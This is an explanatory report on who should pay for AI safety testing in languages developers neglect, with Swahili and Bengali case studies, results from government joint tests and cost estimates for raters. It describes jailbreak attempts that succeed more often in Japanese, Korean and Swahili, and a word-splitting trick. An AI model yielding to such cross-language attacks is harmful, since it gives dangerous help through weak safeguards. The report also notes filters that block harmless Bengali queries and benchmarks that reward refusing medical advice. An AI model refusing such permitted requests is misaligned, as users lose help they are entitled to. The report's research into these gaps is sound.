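# Who should pay for AI safety testing in languages that developers do not prioritize

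## What safety testing in another language involves, and which languages are left out

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in far more languages than their developers test them for safety in. Safety testing checks whether a model gives harmful answers or helps with something dangerous, and developers do most of it in English. Testing in another language takes money and people who know that language well. There is no agreed rule on whether these should come from the companies that train the models, governments, organizations that use the models, charities, or the speakers themselves.

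Jacaranda Health, a health organization in Kenya, runs a text-message service for expectant mothers on low incomes. The news site Context reported that Jacaranda built a Swahili model, UlizaLlama ("AskLlama"), on top of Meta's Llama 3 to improve the service's answers to questions about diet, fetal movement or exercise. According to The Global Health Network, a platform for health researchers, Jacaranda also uses AI models to sort women by their risk during pregnancy and after birth. *To prevent deaths in childbirth, Kenyan moms turn to an AI powered chatbot* (Bouscaren, 2026) gives whether swelling is normal as a typical question. It usually is, but it can also be a sign of pre-eclampsia, which can be fatal. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives results of adversarial safety tests for only eight languages (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*), and Swahili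 is not one of them.

Who should pay to test whether the Swahili answers are safe? Meta trained the model, but it lets others download it and has no dealings with the woman who uses it. Jacaranda chose the model and knows its users, but it would have to pay for testing from a maternal health budget. Kenya's government and foundations also have a reason to pay, since they want fewer deaths in childbirth. The woman bears the risk of an unsafe answer but is the least able to afford testing.

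Some deployments try to avoid the problem by translating. In Malawi, farmers can ask a WhatsApp chatbot called Ulangizi, in Chichewa, how to get rid of weevils in their sweet potatoes. The news site TechCentral reported that it draws on ChatGPT and the government's English-language farming manual. Microsoft, whose cloud services Ulangizi uses, says machine translation turns each question into English before a language model writes the answer. The model then works in a language that its developer has tested, but part of the risk moves to the translation. Translating also doesn't reduce the harm a wrong answer can do. Daniel Mvalo, a Malawian technology specialist, warned in The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) that a chatbot's wrong diagnosis could ruin both the crop and the farmer's livelihood.

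### Terms

In the Kenyan case Meta is the *developer*, the company or institution that trains a model and makes it available. Jacaranda is the *deployer*, the organization that puts it to use with its own users. (The line blurs here, since Jacaranda also retrained the model.)

A *safety evaluation* is any structured test of whether a model produces harmful output or gives dangerous help. In *red teaming*, people try to make a model fail so they can find weaknesses before others do. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers, so testers can compare models or releases. Red teaming can supply the prompts for a benchmark. For example, the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, draws on a contest in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organizers checked them and kept 4,216. Because reading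 thousands of answers is tedious, many testers use an *automated judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers in place of a human rater.

A *supported language* is one the developer officially says its model works in, though models usually answer in many others too. A *low-resource language* has little digital text or labeled data for training and testing models, but it may have many speakers. Bengali, for example, is commonly considered low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*). An *underserved language* is one that people use with AI models but that developers test little or not at all, however many speakers it has.

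Externalities and public goods help explain why too little testing happens. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. If a developer skips testing in Swahili, it saves money, and a patient in Kenya bears the harm of a bad answer. A *public good* is something that many people can use without using it up and that is hard to charge for. An openly published set of Swahili test prompts comes close. If Jacaranda wrote one, Meta and every clinic in Tanzania could use it for free. That is a good reason to publish the prompts, but it gives Jacaranda little reason to pay for them.

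### How a test proceeds

Testers first decide which harms matter to the language's speakers, some of which standard lists miss. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misreadings of Pancasila, the state philosophy. The widely used lists from MLCommons and Llama Guard contain none of the seven. Insults also vary by place. Yong and colleagues explain that in South-East Asia, "banana" disparages people of Asian descent who have adopted Western ways. An outsider is unlikely to guess this, so the work needs people who know the place. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, experts wrote the test queries, and the researchers derived safety policies and reference answers from those queries.

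The next step is to get prompts in the language. Translating an English set is quick, and MultiJail, one of the benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. But translation often introduces errors. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, started with an error rate of 71% in Bengali and reduced it to 12% by having a language model rework the text and humans refine it. ChatGPT refused to translate the unsafe content for SafetyBench. The alternative is to have speakers write prompts from scratch. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items for BengaliMoralBench, including scenarios that a translated English test would be unlikely to include, such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between zakat (obligatory alms) and voluntary charity.

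Running the model is the easy part of testing, except that testers must decide which variety of the language to use. In a document for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Jacaranda said it has to handle Swahili, English, other Kenyan languages, and Sheng, which mixes several. A test in textbook Swahili would miss much of that. Mustafa and Wu found the same gap in 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, which cover only the standard written form of a language.

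Then speakers rate the answers. One summary figure is the *acceptability rate*, the share of a model's answers that raters find safe and relevant. Relevance is included because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Some defenses come close to blocking everything. Mustafa and Wu describe filters that block statistically unusual text, on the assumption that attacks look unusual; in one experiment, such filters blocked 87% of harmless Bengali queries. Yet only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measure false alarms. Automated judges could save raters a lot of time, but Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, cite earlier studies to warn that these judges often disagree with humans on multilingual material, particularly in low-resource languages, where human raters are probably also hardest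 to find.

A failed test does little good until somebody repairs the model. The developer can train it further on examples in the language, or the deployer can add a filter. A repair made in English may not work in other languages. According to Yong and colleagues, training a model to be less toxic transfers well across languages, while training it to refuse harmful requests does not, and nobody fully understands why. Who can make the repair depends on the model. Anyone can download Llama 3 and retrain it, as Jacaranda did. A closed model runs only on the developer's terms, so an outside group that finds a fault in Chichewa can do little more than report it or add a filter.

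A test result applies to only one version of a model, so somebody has to rerun the test at each release. Tests can also become less reliable over time through contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, and if that text includes the test items, the model may have memorized them. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in seven models. They flagged 19 of 28 combinations of model and language for PAWS-X, a paraphrase test from 2019, and none for MILU, a test of Indian languages from late 2024. Detection methods often give different results, so the exact counts are uncertain. Neither is a safety test, but contamination should work the same way for safety tests. A published safety benchmark is a public good that will need replacing, so whoever pays for one will be asked to pay again.

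### Which languages the tests reach

Three surveys give a picture of coverage. They counted different things, so their figures cannot be merged into one number.

| Survey | What it counted | How | Main count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yong and colleagues | Languages studied in safety research | Nearly 300 papers from 2020–2024, from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract; the authors noted each paper's languages and dropped the 28% that were off topic | English appears about ten times as often as Chinese, the runner-up |
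| Mustafa and Wu | Benchmarks, by the languages they focus on | 37 benchmarks from 2019–2026, 27 of them on safety | 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Languages with at least one test dataset of any kind | 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets; a language model extracted the details and people checked them | 219 languages |

English's lead in the research is growing. Yong and colleagues found that English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Smaller languages mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers don't name the language studied, while all the papers on other languages do. The ten-to-one figure is approximate. The keyword search may exaggerate the imbalance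 because research on hate speech, which is an active field outside English, often doesn't use the word "safety". But Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they considered them more linguistically diverse than the big machine learning conferences, which biases the count in the opposite direction.

Mustafa and Wu report that 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of 10 general capability benchmarks. The comparison proves little, because they included those ten as reference points for method. They also observe that the languages with the most safety tests by native authors, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be those in which an institution made a dedicated investment. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa remain largely absent.

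The Microsoft Research survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues covers 219 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak. That count includes every kind of test, from translation to arithmetic, not only safety tests. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 task categories, while the 160 low-resource ones typically have tests in one to three. Many languages appear in only one dataset, but it is unclear how many, because the survey gives the share as 36% and the count as 48 of 219, which is 22%.

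One paper reports only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, almost all for better-resourced languages. That total looks too low, because the paper also classes 7% of its 360 pairings for the ten best-resourced languages as safety, and those alone come to about 25. The figure for the least-resourced class of languages is less doubtful: safety makes up 1% of 178 pairings, or about two.

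Developers' documents show a similar gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published reports and found that 20 supported many languages but only 5 reported multilingual safety training and red teaming. In a different sample of 23 releases from 2024 to 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues found multilingual safety tests in 4. They probably missed at least one, because Llama 3 seems to be in the sample and its report contains results for eight languages. Developers may also test without publishing. Still, the share changed little between the two samples, which were well over a year apart, and was about a fifth in both.

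### Few speakers, or many speakers and little revenue

Underserved languages fall into two groups that raise different arguments about payment. Some have few speakers. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, most of them small, and two of them are among the 219. Other underserved languages have a great many speakers. Swahili, like Spanish and Arabic, appears in at least 19 of the datasets that Uppadhyay and colleagues counted, but it was missing from the safety results for Llama 3. The main thing speakers of these larger languages lack is spending power, although Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes Kurdish and Swahili speakers as sizable markets that AI companies pass over.

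The cost of testing per speaker differs greatly between the two groups. If a decent test cost $100,000 (an invented figure), that would be less than a twentieth of a cent for each of the 230 million Bengali speakers, but $20 each for a language with 5,000 speakers. Not every speaker uses AI, so the cost per user would be higher in both cases, but the gap would still be very large.

A developer can hardly claim that testing in Bengali costs too much for the number of people it protects. It would have to argue that those people bring in too little money, which is a weaker excuse, especially if the model already answers them. For the language with 5,000 speakers, no plausible revenue would cover the test, and a developer required to pay for it might prefer to block the language. Arguments for testing it have to rest on equal treatment or on a state's duties to its minorities, and both suggest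 public or charitable funding. Even with funding, somebody has to write the prompts and rate the answers. Mustafa and Wu call a shortage of research infrastructure, annotators and community representation "institutional scarcity", and they distinguish it from a shortage of text or tests. In a community of 5,000, the few people able to do the work may already have other jobs.

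## How much less safe models are in languages that were not tested

Researchers can only guess how safe a model is in an untested language from results in other languages, and they tend to test languages for which they can find speakers and text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies whose datasets covered 111 languages. Only 7.7% of the datasets included any language with virtually no digital text. The measured safety gaps therefore mostly describe languages like Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. For a language with 5,000 speakers, the gap may be larger, or models may understand the language too poorly to give dangerous help in it.

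### Ten languages, tested by governments

The main evidence from governments is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, published in January 2026. The network brings together AI safety institutes, government-mandated bodies that test advanced AI models. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and published the results as Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

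The prompts came from three existing benchmarks and covered five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and manipulation. In manipulation, often called jailbreaking, a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions. A full set had 699 prompts, 251 of them attempts at manipulation. The number of newly translated prompts was probably nearer 5,000 than the "over 6,000" the institutes report. Their figure would fit nine full sets, but Canada translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi.

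Singapore's institute, which also runs red-teaming challenges of its own, ran the models and wrote the rating guide. A third language model served as the automated judge. Human raters then went through the answers, and where they disagreed with the judge, the human rating counted. The institutes divided up the checking of translations and the rating by language:

| Language | Institute in charge | Answers on which judge and human raters disagreed |
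| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% |
| French | France | 8.3% |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less |
| Swahili | Kenya | 5% or less |

The choice of languages depended partly on who was available. Neither India nor Iran took part, but Canada had speakers of Telugu and Farsi. One native speaker corrected the machine translation into Telugu, and one speaker did all the Telugu rating. Relying on Canada also meant that the Cantonese rater applied Canadian law, so at least one prompt about copyright tested nothing because the copyright had already expired there.

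On average, Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and Model B 73.7%. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English on both models. Non-English answers were usually a little worse, in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Swahili.

Models were weakest at resisting manipulation, and the gap there was much larger. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. Japan's team reports that attempts on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. With 251 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce even the smaller difference. The Korean team counted 98 attempts that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

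Both models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. The acceptability rate in English was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B, though comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference. On one group of 36 privacy prompts, both models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French than in English, a difference of only two or three answers. Over all categories, French and English differed by only about one point.

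The Cantonese rater found no significant disparity with English. But the Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, not manipulation, where the models did worst in the other languages. The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One model replied in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time, so part of the comparison was between two sets of English answers.

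The Telugu rater marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, and some were counted as acceptable for that reason alone. The acceptability rate is supposed to measure relevance as well as harmlessness, so the Telugu rate is probably too high.

### Newer models, and models that do worse in English

Both models in the joint exercise date from 2024. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small or fast versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

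The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five from Anthropic. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it's fairer to count models. At the standard setting, 6 of 16 models did worst in English. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

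Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for why some configurations did worst in English. They checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of the answers they audited. To check whether prompts written by English speakers work best in English, they repeated the test with a different benchmark, and again 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English.

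They also wanted to know what lies behind the averages, and borrowed a method from educational testing. Item response theory separates how able a student is from how hard a question is. Here the student is a model, and the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The first bracket is the model's ability, where θ is its general safety and δ is an adjustment for the language. The second bracket is the difficulty, where β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general, and τ is how much harder it makes this particular prompt. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty.

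The term τ measures how much harder a particular prompt is in a given language than in English, after allowing for the language's general effect. By this measure, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. A model can therefore have a decent average in Swahili and still be weak on particular prompts, which tended to involve physical crimes such as theft. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one run to the next, which makes the joint exercise's results less certain because they come from a single run per language.

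Some of the gaps come from faults in the test. One prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps, and its Bengali translation was about warming up a car instead of stealing one. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested more recent models, but in fewer languages. It gave 14 models 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored each answer from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Of the other twelve models, seven had a lower average across the four languages than in English, two had the same score and three had a higher one. Gemini 2.5 Flash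 had the biggest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages. English makes up a quarter of the second figure, so the average for the other three languages must be about 0.49.

DeepSeek's models again did slightly better outside English. DeepSeek's model gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test, while its models got roughly half the available marks in this one. These absolute scores are hard to reconcile, so only the differences between languages are worth comparing. It is also unclear whether filters that work in Spanish and Japanese would work as well in Hausa.

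*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of small open models instead of their answers. The researchers subtracted each model's average activity on harmless English prompts from its average on harmful ones. Earlier research had linked the resulting direction to refusal. They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English direction reappeared. The figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and for literally translated prompts it was negative in half of the combinations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%, the pairing closest to Jacaranda's.

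This suggests that safety training in English does not transfer well to these languages. But the researchers didn't check whether the models refused, and a model might refuse in Hausa through some other internal mechanism. They also cite earlier work that found that the refusal direction is much the same across languages, although that work covered better-resourced languages.

DeepSeek's model rarely failed in any of the ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, and did worst in English. At least on translated prompts, the safety gap between languages therefore seems to depend partly on how a developer trains its models. This matters for who should pay, because a developer could say there was little to be done if the gap came from the language alone. None of these studies covers the models of late 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

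### Agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading files or sending money. The institutes' follow-up, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and all the tools were simulated. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a password in the text that the agent had to post.

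One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The other averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only because of the stronger agent. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, so most of the differences between languages are too small to show which had the higher pass rate.

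Some of the failures behind the low pass rates were not dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't complete it, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks ended in such execution failures. The institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks, and translation mistakes sometimes broke a tool. Still, the agents did so badly in English that an English pass would be a poor guarantee of safety. Someone deploying an agent in Telugu would get little reassurance from a finding that it is nearly as safe in Telugu as in English.

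### Why automated judges cannot replace speakers

In the joint exercise the judge disagreed with human raters most often in Japanese, which has plenty of text and a national institute. It did much better in Swahili and Malay. So the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages, and a language's resources don't reliably predict where it will be worst. (The French figure is uncertain. France's own team reports about 3% disagreement on whether answers were acceptable and 8% on whether they were refusals.)

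The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. In the Japanese results, human raters found 111 of 800 answers to prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property unacceptable. The judge caught 52 of these and missed 59. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, and the Japanese team concludes that it shows promise as a screening tool. That seems generous, because a tester who trusted every rejection could skip 52 answers but would still have to read the other 748 to find the 59 that the judge missed.

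The Japanese raters could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. For the agent exercise, the institutes kept the verdicts off the main rating sheet and used two judges. One disagreed with humans on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had looked fine in the first exercise. Hiding the verdicts may explain some of the increase in disagreement, but it is impossible to tell how much, because judging an agent's actions is also harder than judging an answer.

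Judges also lack local knowledge. In one case, the judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger with a Western name but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons. Similarly, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that several judges agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a request about violence, but poorly on cultural sensitivity.

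Several studies measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one study listed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), agreement between the LLM judge and humans averaged 0.49 when the judge compared two answers, but 0.31 when it rated one answer alone, as most safety tests require. Agreement was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. Another study listed there did not check its judge against people.

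Older results sound worse than they are. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) had five models judge the same correct answers in a total of 25 languages. It found an average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.3 between languages. But kappa can be very low even when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in one dataset, yet its kappa was 0.14. The study also included no safety questions, only tasks such as summarizing and arithmetic.

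The best evidence for using models as judges comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of 300 answers. But native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. Their perfect agreement with GPT-5.2 on 30 Swahili answers therefore doesn't show whether Swahili speakers would agree with it. The results also depended on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the share of GPT-4o mini's answers rated unsafe rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Where languages differ by only a few points, the choice of judge may affect the results as much as the language does.

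Judges can still be useful, but a Telugu speaker has to check how often the judge is wrong in Telugu, and check again whenever the tester changes judges.

### Harm to speakers and harm to everyone

Most of the prompts in these tests test whether a model will help someone do something wrong. Weak safeguards in Swahili can endanger people anywhere, because a criminal who doesn't know the language can use a translation service for both the request and the answer. The pregnant woman in Kenya faces a different danger, because she asks an honest question and is herself harmed by the bad answer.

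The joint exercise found some bad answers to honest questions, although it wasn't designed to test for them. When a user asked how to deal with a neighbor who was making unlicensed firearms, the model's English answer advised avoiding the neighbor and reporting the matter to the authorities, while its Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbor. On a prompt about denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea and the Farsi answer only mildly disagreed. The rater thought the Farsi answer could reinforce sexism, but it was acceptable under the guidelines. When asked in Swahili what to do about a hacked tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions.

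An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. A reply in garbled Telugu does no harm if the user is a would-be criminal, but a patient who receives one gets no help or misunderstands it. Refusals have the same problem. In *AIR-BENCH Live* a model gets full marks for refusing to give advice in heavily regulated industries, which presumably include medicine, so Jacaranda could not run its service on a model that scored perfectly.

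Who should pay for a test depends on which danger it addresses. Protection against misuse benefits people everywhere, so there is no particular reason to charge Swahili speakers or Kenyan clinics for it. The developer is the obvious candidate because it controls the safeguards and can repair them once for all users. Governments of rich countries also have a selfish reason to contribute, since misuse can harm their citizens even if hardly any of them speak the language. Safeguards that work well on average are not enough, because an attacker can choose the language in which they are weakest. This is another reason to test even a language with 5,000 speakers, provided that models understand it well enough to be dangerous.

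This argument is strongest for capable closed models whose safeguards vary by language. An attacker gains nothing by switching languages if the model is already least safe in English, as 22 of Zhang and colleagues' configurations were. The instructions a model gives in a language it handles badly may also be wrong. And anyone can retrain a downloadable model to stop refusing, which may be easier than finding a language in which it refuses less often.

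Outsiders have much less reason to pay for tests of bad answers to honest questions, because the harm falls mostly on the speakers. That harm grows with the number of people who use the model, so widely used languages such as Swahili and Bengali should come first. Testers won't find these failures by translating a list of crimes. The deployer and the speakers' own government have the most direct interest in this testing, and the developer has one too if it earns money from those users or advertises the language as supported. If everyone paid only for what protects them, tests for misuse would get money first. The joint exercise fits that pattern, since all five of its categories concern whether a model enables or encourages wrongdoing.

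The two dangers overlap in fraud. A scam message in Swahili works only on people who read Swahili, so most of the harm falls on Swahili speakers. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own to the agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation. A developer that tested Swahili only for dangers to the whole world, such as help with weapons, would have no reason to write such tasks.

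## What it costs to test a model in one more language

Kenya's ten fraud tasks had to come from people who know how Kenyans get cheated. Most of the cost of testing a language is the time of people like them, so a rough estimate needs little more than hours and wages:

Total cost = one-time cost + number of releases × cost per release

One-time cost = hours spent defining local harms, writing prompts and writing a rating guide × hourly pay

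Cost per release = (answers × raters × minutes per answer ÷ 60 × hourly pay) + repair and retesting

Prompts take most of the one-time hours because there are hundreds of them. Defining the harms takes less time but requires more experienced people. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset for ten African languages, uses ten categories of harm drawn from an English benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and meetings with two experts on AI governance in Africa. The rating guide has to settle borderline cases, such as harmful advice that follows a warning. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes were still refining their guide during the joint exercise, when they added a "not applicable" label.

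The number of answers to rate is the number of prompts times the number of models times the number of runs. Vij and colleagues recommend several runs per language, and rating three runs would cost three times as much as rating one. The cost of repair is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how the developer trains its model. The cost of retesting is easier to estimate because a developer that reruns the whole set after a repair pays for the rating again.

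Developers can share the one-time work if somebody publishes it. They can't share ratings, because each model gives its own answers, though they could hire the same trained raters. And only the developer of a closed model can retrain it. (The "one-time" cost also comes back eventually, since contamination makes published prompts less reliable.)

### A worked example

Suppose a tester adapts all 699 English prompts from the joint exercise to a new language and runs each one once on each of two models. If each prompt takes 15 minutes to adapt, adapting the set takes about 175 hours. The two models give 1,398 answers, and if two raters each spend four minutes on every answer, rating takes about 186 hours in total.

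Pay varies a lot by place. For *Bridging the Gap* (2024), researchers hired translators online and paid them at least $8.75 an hour to translate a reasoning test into eight African languages. They compared this with South Africa's average wage of $7.30 an hour, since South Africans speak four of the languages. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, researchers paid 50 students at a leading university in Southeast Asia $18 an hour, which they describe as higher than usual. The 32 native speakers who checked data for *SEA-Guard* (2026), a similar project, also earned $18 an hour.

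| Task | Hours | At $8.75 an hour | At $18 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting 699 prompts | 175 | $1,529 | $3,146 |
| Rating 1,398 answers, two raters each | 186 | $1,631 | $3,355 |
| Total | 361 | $3,160 | $6,501 |

Fifteen minutes per prompt is probably generous. For *TukaBench*, a set of adversarial prompts in African languages, speakers needed 4–6 minutes to correct a machine-translated prompt and 7–10 minutes if they also adapted it to local conditions (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026). But 251 of the 699 prompts try to manipulate the model, and some use tricks, such as splitting up a forbidden word, that may be slow to recreate in another language.

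Four minutes per answer could be too short. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of how to rate translations, trained assessors took about ten minutes per item and professional experts took about 21 minutes. They had to mark and grade individual errors, which is more work than deciding whether an answer is acceptable. At ten minutes per answer, the total in the example would rise to about $5,600 at the lower wage and $11,500 at the higher one.

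The example also leaves out the cost of the list of harms, the rating guide, repair and running a team. Azime and colleagues had 30 annotators, plus 15 people to coordinate, check and administer their work. Recruitment costs money too. The *SEA-SafeguardBench* team paid candidates for a trial round even if they failed it. Finding people who could do the task properly took a long time for *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages* (2025), a study of made-up facts. Safety raters also have to read violent and sexual material, so a responsible employer would budget for breaks and for people who quit.

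Even if all this tripled the bill, the total would be just under $20,000 at the higher wage, which is very little for a company that trains large language models. A first round in 100 languages, at $6,500 each, would cost $650,000. For a language with 5,000 speakers, $6,500 is $1.30 per speaker, rather than the $20 implied by an invented price of $100,000. Raters' wages are therefore not a good reason for a developer to skip a language, though the difficulty of finding and managing raters in 100 languages might be. A clinic or a volunteer group may not be able to afford even $6,500.

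Rating a single model takes about 93 hours per release, so after two releases the tester has spent more time on rating than on the one-time work of adapting the prompts. A developer with four releases a year would pay about $6,700 a year for rating at the higher wage, not counting any retesting. A one-off grant for a test set would therefore leave most of the long-run cost unfunded.

### What real projects paid

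Few projects publish their costs. Uppadhyay and colleagues found details of pay for only 17 of the 51 multilingual benchmarks they audited. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), an exam-style test of general knowledge, reports a total cost of nearly $80,000, including AI translation, expert checks and computing. *MuBench* (2025), which tests general abilities, reports spending about $57,000 on AI translation and $31,000 on human experts at $16 an hour.

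The best figures for safety prompts come from Akinode and colleagues, who paid $0.50 to correct a prompt, $0.40 to check a prompt that mixes the language with English, and $0.20 to rate an answer. In each of six languages, speakers corrected 693 prompts (counting 50 that two people corrected), checked 343 mixed prompts and gave 750 ratings. These payments come to about $630 per language.

| Project | Languages | What the figure covers | Cost per language |
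| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MMLU-ProX* | 29 | Translation, expert checks, computing | About $2,800 |
| *MuBench* | 61 | AI translation and human experts | About $1,450 |
| Akinode and colleagues | 6 | Payments to speakers | About $630 |
| *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages* | 30 | Test data made by GPT-4 | $77 |

The $630 is low partly because speakers rated the answers to only 50 prompts, while an automated judge rated the rest. The pay was also low, at 50 cents for 4–10 minutes of work, or $3 to $7.50 an hour, although Akinode and colleagues say the rates matched what the annotators had quoted. At those piece rates, the worked example would cost about $900, not including the researchers' time.

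Azime and colleagues asked much more of their speakers. For each language, three people judged about 500 scenarios, labeled about 2,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, and then sorted the prompts into categories. That is roughly 13,500 judgments per language before anyone checked a translation or tested a model. At 20 cents each, they would cost $2,700. The team says only that it paid "in accordance with international wage standards".

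Some of the labor never appears in a budget. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026), a collection of exam questions in 91 languages, offered native speakers a choice between $0.50–0.70 per question and co-authorship. Researchers may be happy to take the credit, but a hospital or bank that wants a test has nothing comparable to offer. The questions also came from existing exams, whereas harmful requests for a safety test have to be written from scratch.

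The largest estimate comes from *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which puts the cost of the benchmarks in 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 at more than $11 million. This assumes that each example costs $0.10, which implies about 110 million examples, or more than 50,000 per paper. At the $0.50 that speakers earned per safety prompt, the total would be $55 million. But many of the biggest datasets consist of news or social media text that may have needed little human work, so $0.10 could be too high for them. The $11 million is a rough estimate of what a whole research field spent in four years, mostly on tasks like classifying text, so it is of very little use for estimating the price of a safety test.

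Wu and colleagues also complain that teams work in isolation and pay to solve the same problems several times. Their complaint applies to safety prompts too.

### Is it enough to translate English tests?

Translation is the most common way to cover many languages at once. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of dataset-language pairs were translated from English. Wu and colleagues report that 61% of benchmarks involve no translation. Both findings can be true because a translated benchmark usually covers more languages than one written from scratch.

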